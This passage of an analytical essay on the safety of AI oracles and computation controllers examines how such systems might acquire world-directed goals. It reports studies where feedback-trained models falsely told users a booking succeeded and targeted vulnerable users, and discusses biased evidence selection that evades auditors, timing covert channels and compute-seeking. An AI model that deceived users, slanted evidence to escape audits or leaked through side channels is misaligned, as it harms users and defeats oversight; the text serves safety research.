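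Bengio and colleagues' defence therefore relies more on the system's lack of goals than on a lack of influence. They observe that earlier proposals mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They intend instead to train the system inside its box, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

Plans are a harder case because they can contain dangerous steps no matter who wrote them. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), which the blogger Raemon based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes an imaginary list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. According to the dialogue, most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of doing that conflict with human values, because those values are complex and a plan needs a lot of detail to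 respect them. The list therefore contains dangerous plans even before any agent has chosen one or carried it out.

According to the dialogue, people screening the plans may fail to recognise a harmful one, and they would have to read a great many before they found a good one. Training the oracle to produce only plans that seem reasonable might make matters worse, because the dangers in some of those plans could be hard to spot.

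Richard Ngo, a researcher whose debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky prompted the dialogue, objected in the comments that the argument has the same form for every task. It clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, and he guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven. He was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy. The argument therefore does not show whether curing cancer is more like winning at chess or taking over the galaxy. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world.

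Even an oracle that gives chess advice is safe only while its search is limited to moves on the board. One commenter imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster, and being advised to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. The question is polite and contains no falsehood, but the grandmaster would realise that his opponent knew about an affair, and would lose on purpose.

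A controller could contribute to such a plan without any goal of its own. It decides which kinds of plan the system examines and when the search ends. If training scores it on how likely the chosen plan is to succeed, it will learn to direct the search towards whatever works.

Defenders of oracles reply that an answer chosen for its effects is different from an answer that just has effects. By the causal test for goals, only an answer chosen for its effects has to change when people start responding to it differently.

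Suppose the committee that approves drugs starts doing the opposite of whatever a safety estimate suggests. A system that chooses its estimates to get drugs approved would have to start giving pessimistic ones, while a system that reports its actual estimate would not change its answers. The same test can distinguish two controllers that both skip the five unfavourable trials. A controller that skips them because their reports are long will still do so after retraining with the contrary committee, but one that learned to skip them because approvals earned it a reward will learn to skip the favourable trials instead.

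In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, a critic of this reply pointed out that many people want to use an oracle's outputs as directly as possible, for instance by asking what code to put in a robot and then running it. A defender of oracles agreed that asking an oracle for plans could draw some agency out of it, as could connecting it to the world in a feedback loop, but found requests for plans much less worrying.

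The defence works best for questions that have one right answer. "Is this drug safe?" nearly has one, once someone has defined "safe". "What code should the robot run?" has no right answer until someone says what the robot is for, and then a good answer is one that achieves that purpose in the world. A truthful oracle can still list the likely effects of each program, but the controller or its users have to choose which programs it examines.

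### When human approval is the reward

A chatbot acts mainly by writing text, so experiments with chatbots can show what happens when human reactions decide which text is best. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They gave 11 leading models 11,587 prompts and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

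Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who received endorsing replies with those who received critical ones.

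| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral style of reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return for advice. In messages to the other party in the dispute, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

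The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This resembles the trial results example, because a reply can mislead by leaving out one side of a dispute. It also means people gave higher ratings to advice that contained less of the relevant information.

Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more. This correlation comes from one experiment, but it matters for a system like the Scientist AI, whose designers present it as disinterested. If users believe that description, a biased selection of evidence could mislead them more than the same selection from a chatbot they distrust.

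Cheng and colleagues infer from their participants' ratings that training models on such ratings would encourage sycophancy, and probably already has, but they did not train any model on the ratings themselves. All the participants lived in the United States. The experiments had no neutral comparison group, because people often read neutral replies as endorsement, so the measured gap combines the effects of endorsement and criticism.

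Two years earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had carried out the training itself, though with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users and give thumbs up or thumbs down. They repeatedly trained the model on this feedback, using about 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

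In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage the booking, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather, which did not require a lie. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which also required no lie and made users much more likely to go ahead.

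Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy setting susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

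These results show what training can produce when some users reward bad answers, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues accept that the setting in which users benefit from harmful choices is unrealistic. They also mention work from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

### Controllers that write no text

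In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model could choose every word. A stopping controller has two options and can only select among answers that another model produces anyway. It could not add a false report of a successful booking if none of the language model's answers included one, and it can convey only a few bits per question.

However, the controller can cause the model to leave things out. Suppose a frozen language model usually begins its advice by sympathising with the user and considers the other person's side only later. A controller rewarded with users' ratings could learn to stop the model before it considers the other side. In the live chat experiment, endorsing replies scored about 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. If a shorter, one-sided draft raised ratings by a similar amount, the controller would receive more reward by stopping early even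 with no penalty for computation, and a penalty per token would increase the advantage.

Such a controller might also learn to treat users differently. BELT reads its language model's hidden states, which in a conversation would reflect what the user had written. If those states showed which users respond well to flattery, a similar controller trained on ratings could stop early only for those users. A single decision to stop or continue can determine whether an answer is affirming or balanced.

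This is an extrapolation, since neither Cheng and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues studied a controller that only selects computations. It assumes that the language model produces drafts that differ in the right way and that the controller can predict the difference. It also depends on the reward. BELT was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems, so pleasing people did not increase its reward. The GPT-5 router is a closer match because it learned partly from users' preferences.

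### Can a neutral estimator catch a biased generator?

Fornasiere and colleagues hold the generator to lower safety standards than the estimator that checks its work, and accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. They compare the arrangement to proof systems and to the separation of powers, in which an independent court evaluates charges that the executive brings.

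However, a court also hears the defence. An impartial judge who heard only the prosecution's witnesses could convict an innocent person even if every witness told the truth. The Scientist AI has one generator, so the equivalent of a defence would have to come from variety in that generator's proposals or from a second generator rewarded for finding what the first left out.

Even so, the estimator does more than check statements one at a time. The Explainer selects questions and the Predictor answers them, whereas the controller in the trial results example selected facts. If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, the choice of questions cannot bias the result.

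Real networks are not fully consistent, and this is where the Explainer gains some influence. Suppose the Predictor, asked directly, gives a 0.50 probability that the drug is safe. The Explainer could propose either of two statements (all the numbers are invented):

| Proposed statement | Probability that it is true | Drug is safe if it is true | Drug is safe if it is false | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
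| The largest trial found no serious side effects | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Regulators withdrew a related drug | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

An Explainer that always proposed the statement about the trial would raise the answer to 0.62, and one that always proposed the statement about the related drug would lower it to 0.45. If a regulator approves drugs when the answer is above 0.5, the choice of statement decides whether the drug is approved. A consistent Predictor would give the same probability in all three cases.

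According to Bengio and colleagues, an explanation that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion must violate the consistency constraints among its probabilities, and the training objective penalises such violations. They conclude that a deliberated answer that wrongly declares something safe cannot combine plausible steps with a harmful conclusion without incurring this penalty.

This is a good argument for an Explainer that only selects questions. The penalty shrinks the gap between 0.45 and 0.62, which gives the Explainer less room to steer. But the penalty applies during training, to the kinds of query that training covers, and it reduces inconsistency without eliminating it. It also doesn't make the Explainer's selections fairer; it makes them matter less.

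Choosing when to stop deliberating can bias the answer even when the Predictor is consistent, because each round uses randomly sampled truth values. For the statement about the trial, a single round gives 0.9 or 0.2, and the average of ten rounds typically differs from 0.62 by about 0.11. A controller that could stop as soon as the average looked favourable would publish answers that were too high. Fixing the number of rounds in advance would prevent this.

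The consistency penalties do not protect against a controller that selects among established facts. If a tool retrieves the five favourable trial reports and they enter the query as context, 92% is the right answer given that context. No probabilities conflict, so the penalties do not apply. The design requires the system to label imported documents with their sources before the Predictor uses them, which helps when a source is unreliable. The labels would help with biased selection only if they also recorded how the tool had searched and what else it had found.

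The rule that the Explainer must include the truth of any claim in the query also gives limited protection. It stops the Explainer from discussing a company's press release without considering whether the release is accurate. But the rule guarantees the inclusion of only one statement, and the Explainer chooses the others. In the trial results example, a controller forced to include one unfavourable result could still add four favourable ones, for a total of +1.5 and an answer of 82%.

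Whether an Explainer would learn to select one-sided evidence depends mainly on how training scores it. Suppose half the drugs with such mixed results have turned out to be safe. An answer of 92% then has an expected log loss of 1.33, compared with 0.69 for an answer of 50%. Training for accuracy on a fixed record of past outcomes would therefore strongly discourage one-sided selection.

A reward for making the Predictor more certain would do the opposite. Uncertainty, measured as entropy in the same units, is 0.69 when the Predictor's answer is 50% and 0.27 when it is 92%. A controller rewarded for reducing uncertainty would gain 0.42 by evaluating only the five favourable results and nothing by evaluating all ten. It would gain the same amount by evaluating only the five unfavourable results, so this reward encourages overconfidence without favouring either conclusion about the drug. In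 2025 the designers suggested training for short explanations that reduce uncertainty. Such training would need a safeguard against this overconfidence.

It is therefore reasonable to hold the generator to a lower standard for the truth of its proposals, which the estimator can check, but less reasonable for how it selects them. Auditors can read the proposed statements, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make hidden goals easier to discover. But readers notice a false statement more easily than a missing one, so auditors would also need to compare selections across many queries. If a fair selection of five results leans towards the favourable side half the time, twenty selections would all lean that way by chance only about once in a million. A generator that slanted its selections on just 2% of queries, the share of users that the model in the therapy experiment learned to target,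 would be much harder to catch, because a random sample of 200 queries would contain only about four slanted selections.

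## Running time and computing power as routes to the outside

Premise 2 of the argument is that the controller's computations reach the world only through the system's intended output. But every computation takes time and occupies a machine, and people or other programs can notice both. Security researchers have studied such routes since the 1970s, mainly to stop programs from leaking private data. Their work lets us estimate how much information could leave a controller this way and what preventing this would require.

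### The confinement problem

Suppose a company runs another firm's program on its payroll records and doesn't want the program to pass the records to that firm. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) gave the name "confinement problem" to the problem of constraining a running program so that it can send information to nobody except the customer who called it.

Some leaks on Lampson's list are easy to foresee, such as the program writing data to a file that its owner can open, or storing the data until its owner next uses the program. Lampson therefore required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, and the Scientist AI design places the same requirement on the Predictor. Less obviously, the program could encode information in the bill, which its owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it uses the processor and disk, so that a second program on the same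 machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson pointed out that suitable coding would make even this route reliable, as long as the program had any effect on the machine's performance.

He called the bill a legitimate channel because it already conveys information, and he called the load on the machine a covert channel because nobody meant it to convey any. Both are side channels for a controller, since neither is the answer to the question. The bill is relevant again now that companies charge for AI by the token, because every token of reasoning that a controller allows adds to it.

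Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Since a controller is embedded in the world, in the sense of *Embedded Agency*, nobody can prove premise 2 for every possible route. An engineer can still measure and limit the known routes.

### Why running time depends on the question

A rule that runs 50 simulations on every question takes about the same time on each. A controller is useful because it stops early when the answer is clear and continues when it isn't, so its running time depends on what the computations find. If it stopped at the same point whatever they found, it would be no better than the fixed rule.

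The earlier system starts with a probability of 0.7 for "yes". Its controller stops if the first computation leads to 0.9, but if it leads to 0.5, the controller runs a second, which leads to 0.9 or 0.1. Someone who sees only the response time can tell that a quick answer was "yes", while a slow answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, demonstrated this effect in networks that vary how much they compute. One of them classified photographs of skin moles and could stop at any of three points. A quick result meant the mole was more likely to be benign. Across the six kinds of network they tested, knowing the response time multiplied an observer's chance of guessing a private attribute correctly by up to 9.89. Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) note in *FedLeaks* that not every such network leaks. The running time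 has to be correlated with something an observer cares about.

### Counting the bits in a delay

If an observer can distinguish 16 response times, each response time carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Over 10,000 queries, the observer can therefore learn at most 40,000 bits, equivalent to 5,000 characters of text at 8 bits each. Choosing each query in light of earlier timings doesn't raise this maximum. *Mirage* (2026), which analyses timing leaks from language-model servers, proves that a limit per query still holds in that case.

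Noise lowers these figures. Suppose network delays cause the observer to mistake one response time in five for one of its two neighbours (counting the longest and shortest as neighbours, to keep the calculation simple). The capacity then falls from 4 bits to about 3.1. Even much heavier noise leaves some capacity, which illustrates Lampson's point about small effects. If there are only two response times and the observer identifies the right one just 55% of the time, each query carries 0.007 bits, but 10,000 queries carry about 72.

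These bits are in addition to those the output can carry. A Scientist AI that releases 8-bit numbers could convey up to 12 bits per query instead of 8. For a guardrail that only allows or blocks an action, the limit would rise from 1 bit to 5.

Timing doesn't raise a limit that comes from the controller's own options. A controller like BELT, with 21 possible stopping points, can convey at most 4.4 bits by any route. But timing can reveal choices that the answer would hide. If the model would give the same answer at all 21 points, a reader can't tell from the answer where BELT stopped, but can tell from the response time. The Explainer has no such limit, so the bits in the delay add to its total.

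### What observers have learned from language models

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that common techniques for speeding up language models make response times depend on the content. On open-source systems, they could tell from encrypted traffic with more than 90% precision whether a conversation was about, for example, medical advice or coding.

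Chat services usually send a response piece by piece as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, a larger study of 28 commercially available models, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to use size and timing to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a scale where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. Classifiers that used only size typically scored between 93% and 97%, while those that used only timing scored about 70%.

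The difference matters here because the sizes mostly reflect the text of the answer, which is the intended output in an envelope that shows its shape. Timing is closer to what a controller of computation affects, and it gave away much less. (Sizes can be very revealing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites research in which the lengths of tokens were enough to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.)

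Lampson's example of system load also has a modern version. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program on one graphics processor timed its own work to learn about a language model on another processor that shared the same server's main memory. The program could detect when the model was generating text and estimate the length of each response. Its length estimates scored between 0.95 and 0.998 across models from three families, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers also used the channel to infer whether the model had refused a request.

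Of these systems, an image network that can finish early is the most similar to a stopping controller. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used response time to identify where such a network had stopped, with over 99% accuracy. They then trained networks to stop at a point that depended on a property of the image unrelated to the task. They could infer this property from the response time with an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative method. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1.3%, so a controller's running time can carry extra information without any obvious sign in its test results.

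### From leaking to steering

In all of these studies, people built the receiver and supplied the motive. The network that classified moles faster when they were benign was saving computation on easy photographs, not sending a message, and an observer made use of the pattern. Even the image networks trained by Tian and colleagues served the purpose of the people who trained them.

A controller could send coded messages through its running time only if someone outside decoded them and acted on them, and if its training favoured the messages that got results. This is far-fetched without an accomplice. But a delay can also affect people who aren't decoding anything, and this seems the more realistic concern.

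Suppose a system is about to publish an alarming forecast for a bank at half past four, and the bank's branches close at five. If the controller stops the computation now, depositors have half an hour to queue for their money. If it continues for another 45 minutes and the forecast comes out the same, the bank has all night to arrange emergency funding. The choice of when to stop may decide whether the bank survives, but a limit on the length of the output makes no distinction between the two cases because the published number is identical.

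Training would reward a controller for timing its forecasts this way only if its score depended on what happened to the bank rather than on a fixed record.

### The evolved radio

Selection can find physical routes that nobody intended, without a plan. The best-known case is an experiment by Paul Layzell, which Bird and Layzell described in *The Evolved Radio* in 2002. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without capacitors, the usual timing component. A computer generated circuits, built each one on a board of programmable switches, measured its output, and bred new circuits from the best.

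Steady oscillation almost never arises by chance in such a circuit, so early attempts made no progress. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily because they had become radio receivers. They amplified signals from nearby computers, using the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Those signals happened to be stable for the two thousandths of a second that the measurement lasted.

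Other circuits in the same line of research also depended on laboratory equipment. Some needed the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because current flowed through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

The radio brought information into the circuit and sent nothing out, so it is not an example of a system influencing the world. It also arose under unusual conditions, in which the computer scored each circuit's physical behaviour and Layzell had relaxed the design rules that normally keep stray electrical effects out. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced it, because in a simulation the experimenter has to specify every way the circuit and its surroundings can interact.

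Their argument is mildly reassuring about controllers trained in software, because radio waves can't improve the score of a stopping rule fitted to recorded mathematics problems. But the physical machine can still affect the score, depending on how developers penalize computation. BELT's penalty counts tokens, which are the same on any computer. If it counted seconds instead, the score would depend on the machine's speed and on what else it was running. Training could then unintentionally favour choices that suit one particular server when it is less busy.

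### What it costs to close the channel

A system can hide its running time by releasing every answer after the same delay. That delay has to be as long as the slowest question needs, or the controller will be cut off before it finishes the hardest questions. Rounding up to one of a few permitted release times adds less delay but still reveals some information about the running time. The table assumes that, before any delay is added, answers take an even number of seconds from 2 to 32, with each time equally likely.

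| Permitted release times | Most bits per query | Most bits over 10,000 queries | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4 | 40,000 | 17 seconds |
| 8, 16, 24 and 32 seconds | 2 | 20,000 | 20 seconds |
| 16 and 32 seconds | 1 | 10,000 | 24 seconds |
| 32 seconds only | 0 | 0 | 32 seconds |

Halving the capacity adds three seconds here, which many users would accept. Closing the channel slows answers more when most questions are easy. If nine questions in ten took 2 seconds and the tenth took 32, the average wait would be 5 seconds, and releasing every answer at 32 seconds would make it more than six times as long.

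Delaying an answer until a fixed deadline hides the response time from the user, but the machine's load still drops as soon as the controller stops. To hide the load too, the system has to keep computing until the deadline and discard the extra work. Every query then uses as much computing as the slowest one, which eliminates the saving that justified the controller. Lampson had already proposed slowing a program down or generating pointless disk activity for this purpose, and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. Two years later, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

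Modern services face the same trade-off. McDonald and Bar Or note that sending data in equal pieces at a constant rate gives strong protection but uses more bandwidth and slows responses. They tested three lighter defenses on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model: padding the pieces to random lengths, sending several tokens at once, and mixing in dummy data. Each lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. OpenAI and Microsoft have still adopted the padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the known attack impractical.

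*Mirage* equalises response times in a narrower case. A server can respond faster when it has already stored part of the work for a prompt, so *Mirage* delays those responses to match the times for new prompts. In the ideal model, an observer then learns nothing from timing about whether the work was stored. The equivalent for a controller would be to make easy questions take as long as hard ones.

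The scaffold, not the controller, should set any of these delays, because a controller that set its own release time would control the channel the delay is meant to close.

### Time in the Scientist AI's formal model

In the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a release is either a *B*-bit number or an abstention. The main text has no variable for how long the system took or how much computation it used. The Predictor is a mathematical function from queries to probabilities, so two programs that compute the same function count as the same Predictor in the formalism, even if one takes a second and the other an hour.

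The guardrail also misses the effects of running time, because it only compares releasing a number with releasing none. In the bank example, it treats a forecast released at half past four and an identical one released at a quarter past five as the same release, with one estimated effect. Requiring the Predictor to keep no memory doesn't prevent these effects either, because its running time can affect people even if it depends only on the present query.

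Bengio and colleagues' examples of harm include a system that sets up lasting communication channels outside the audited infrastructure and one that concentrates computing resources beyond a set threshold. In their formal model, though, the system can contribute to these harms only through the numbers it releases.

The gap looks fairly easy to fill. The designers could include the release time in the definition of a release, so that the guardrail has to evaluate the effect of each number at each time. The framework's statements can describe anything in natural language, so the Predictor could already estimate the effect of a delay if asked. Alternatively, the scaffold could release every answer on a fixed schedule, which would make the formal model accurate about response times without changing the mathematics. The ban on rewarding the Predictor for consequences applies in either case, so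 the omission gives a controller no motive to use the influence it allows.

### Computing power as something to gain

Running time is also a resource for the controller itself. Apart from any penalty for computing, a controller rewarded for accuracy never loses by computing more, as long as the system can ignore unhelpful results. Only that penalty or a fixed limit stops it. Training might therefore teach a system to obtain more computing power to produce better answers.

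A small game-playing network has done something like this. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze, and one wrong push can ruin a level because boxes can't be pulled back. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that performs a fixed amount of computation per move. They found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level before pushing anything. These extra moves give it more computation, and its internal plan changes 60% faster during the circles than at other times.

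The behaviour appeared during training, even though each step carried a penalty of 0.1 points. Finishing a level earned 10 points. Counting only that bonus, six steps of pacing, with a total penalty of 0.6, would raise the expected score on any level where they increased the chance of success by more than six percentage points. The real threshold is lower because failing a level also wastes steps. When the researchers gave the network six free thinking steps at the start, its success rate rose by 4.7% overall and by more on levels with long solutions. They also retrained it with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. Standing still then made up a larger share of the steps it spent in circles, while the total number of those steps stayed the same. This suggests that the network was circling to gain time, not because of anything about the route.

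A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes a mechanism that explains why time helps. According to the paper, the network stores its plan as activity that marks which way each box will move from each square. It extends the plan a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can form. Erasing the stored activity in the 59 channels that hold the plan lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing 37 other channels.

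The Sokoban network acted in its environment to gain computing time, because it could compute for longer only by making another move. Its circling did no harm in a puzzle, but a delivery robot that learned the same behaviour would block the pavement while it planned its route. The case also shows that a system can learn to seek more computation even when its training objective doesn't include computation, provided that computing for longer increases its total reward.

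A purely internal controller has no moves to make and needs none to get more computation, because it can choose "continue". The retrained Sokoban network stood still more once standing still carried little penalty, which suggests that a system will use the direct route to more computation when it has one. The harder case is a controller that has reached its limit and would still gain from continuing.

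How much the controller can do then depends on the system around it. If the scaffold enforces a fixed limit, "continue" stops working when the limit is reached. But many operators add servers automatically when demand rises, so a controller that computes longer than necessary today can cause the operator to provide more machines tomorrow, through internal actions alone. As with the controller that unsettled its own market, training could reward the controller for that later gain only by comparing whole controllers over a long period of live use. Fitting the controller to recorded attempts, as Ni and colleagues did with BELT, avoids the problem because the controller's choices cannot add computation to attempts that have already been recorded.

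The controller might also use its answer to ask for more computing time. An Explainer could propose the statement "this question needs more computing time", and a user who read it might raise the limit. The statement would often be true and useful. An abstention could have the same effect if users tend to resubmit unanswered questions with a higher limit. Training would encourage the controller to use either as a tactic only if it rewarded the controller for what happened on the later attempt.

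A fixed budget per question blocks most of these routes. If every question gets the same amount of computation, and the system always uses all of it, the load on the machine no longer depends on the question and the controller can't trigger the purchase of more servers. The controller can still choose which computations to run, but not when to stop. Easy questions then use as much computation as hard ones, which is the waste that controllers were meant to prevent. A cap that allows early stopping uses much less computation and still prevents the controller from taking more than its share, but it leaves the timing channel open.

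The people who cap a controller's running time have their own reasons to raise the cap. A company that charges by the token earns more when its controller runs longer, as long as customers keep paying. If the company selects controllers by revenue, it may keep one that deliberates too much, and then buy more computers to run that controller.

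## Whether world-directed goals could form without being rewarded

A controller might acquire a goal in the world even if training never rewards it for outside effects. For example, some language models that earned rewards only for passing programming tests later became more willing to frame a colleague for misconduct. The absence of rewards for outside effects therefore doesn't by itself show that a controller has no goals in the world.

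### Planning one's own thoughts

Controlling computation is already a kind of means-end reasoning, because the controller chooses each computation for how it is likely to improve the answer. Many tasks need only simple versions of this. For example, a weather service could have a small network choose which clouds to simulate in detail, and reward it by how much each simulation improved the forecast. But to predict what a mathematician will conclude after two weeks of work, a system probably has to split the problem into parts, choose which to try first and abandon approaches that fail. A system that does this plans its own thoughts about as well as the mathematician does.

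The worry is that such a general skill won't stay confined to thoughts. Training might produce an inner optimizer, a search process inside the network with an objective that may differ from the one trained for. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this danger in a 2019 paper on learned optimization. Applied to a controller of computation, the argument has five steps:

1. To choose computations well on hard questions, the controller has to plan.
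2. Training produces a general planner, not a collection of narrow rules.
3. The planner can use a model of the outside world, including the effects of the system's answers.
4. The planner prefers some outside outcomes to others.
5. It selects computations that bring those outcomes about.

The strength of the argument depends on the controller. BELT makes its choice with a linear rule fitted to a few predictions, which leaves little room for a general planner. The Explainer is a better candidate because it has to propose relevant statements about almost anything, which requires a good model of the world. If it preferred some outcomes, it could use its influence over the answers to promote them.

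The fourth step, from modelling outside outcomes to preferring some of them, is the weakest. A planner needs an objective, but "a more accurate answer using little computation" is a complete objective that involves nothing outside the system. A chess program searches through millions of positions without favouring any outcome beyond the board.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is often cited in support of the worry. Gwern uses "actions internal to a computation" to describe the choices a network can make during a calculation, such as which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to continue. He argues that these choices improve performance, so developers will keep adding them. He also warns that a planner inside a question-answering system might discover dangerous subgoals while "planning how to plan". His evidence for the performance gains is extensive, but it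 doesn't show that the warning is correct. A network can learn to act on its own calculation, for example by choosing which words in a sentence to concentrate on, without having a preference for how the world turns out.

### Where an outside preference could come from

One possible source of world-directed goals is an ambiguity in what counts as accuracy. A controller trained on a file of banks whose fate is already settled might acquire the objective of bringing its forecast closer to what happens, or of making the forecast and the event agree by any available means. Both objectives earn the same score on every bank in the file, because nothing the controller does can change the past. They lead to different behaviour only when the system publishes forecasts that depositors read. The second objective then favours a forecast of 0.95 that causes a bank run over a forecast of 0.2 that doesn't.

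A fixed record therefore removes the reward for steering, but can't show which of these objectives the controller has learned. There is some reason to expect the harmless one, because a controller can pursue it by estimating how much each computation will improve the forecast, without considering what happens after publication. The other objective requires extra reasoning that training doesn't reward, which makes it less likely but still possible.

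World-directed goals could also arise because computing power is useful. A controller that aims only at better answers may still benefit from more computation, as the Sokoban network did when it walked in circles to gain time. The outside world would then matter to it as a means of getting more computation, because people and budgets determine how much it gets. This depends on how far ahead its objective extends, since a server that arrives next month can't help with an objective that ends with the present answer.

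The third source, and the one with the most evidence behind it, is human text. People often write about their goals, and a system that learns to imitate their writing can also learn to imitate the pursuit of those goals. Gwern says he considered the danger from inner planners mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could play an agent after learning only to predict text. Bengio and colleagues also treat imitation as a main source of unintended goals. They separate claims from facts in the training data partly for this reason, and they don't start the Predictor from an existing language model.

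### A predictor with no concept of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed blocking the argument by keeping the system from identifying itself in its model of the world. The system would learn to predict data from the internet, but nothing in its world model would be marked as "me". If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news stories that such a project exists without concluding that it *is* the project. To look for a cancer cure, a user would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. Byrnes argues that a system with no idea that it physically exists would not manipulate people or try to preserve itself.

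He presented the idea as preliminary brainstorming and corrected parts of it himself. He had given Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method with unlimited computing power, as a clear example of a system without a self-model, but later conceded that this was not obvious, since the method chooses a predictive program, which might model itself. One critic agreed that an oracle without a self-model would probably avoid the problems of agency, but objected that nobody knows how to keep a system unaware of itself. Knowing that it affects the world often helps a system make predictions, so training for prediction may well produce this knowledge. Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself, yet acts much like a process that preserves itself and acquires resources.

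Byrnes's proposal is hard to apply to a controller of computation. He says that a system can learn how its decisions affect the world only if it knows both what it is doing internally and what those operations cause outside, and he wants to remove the internal knowledge. But a controller needs some of that knowledge, because it has to keep track of which computations it has run and what they returned. In a footnote, Byrnes says that a system without a reward signal might need a mechanism to direct its attention to whatever needs the most accurate modelling. He suggests programming this mechanism by hand, in which case his design would have no learned controller.

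Engineers who want a learned controller could still keep its record of computations separate from the world model. Byrnes suggests separating self-knowledge in general this way. BELT is already close to this separation, because its training on recorded attempts never connected "continue" with anything a reader does.

The Scientist AI takes the opposite approach. Its Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own published answers, so its safety depends on having no preference about those effects, not on being unaware of them. A commenter on the forum post *Tools want to become agents* defended the general idea that being aware of one's own workings is not the same as having goals, and suspected that people who expect a self-aware system to want to survive are generalising from humans and animals. That is a fair objection to deriving goals from self-knowledge, but goals could still come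 from imitation or an ambiguous objective, and self-knowledge would then make them easier to pursue.

### A limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about inner optimizers with a theorem about probabilities. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. The theorem in their July 2026 paper states:

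*chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell*

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the ideal Bayesian answers. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest number by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. The table uses invented numbers to show how R_shell and C_bad combine.

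| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Multiplied by | Dangerous after training | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
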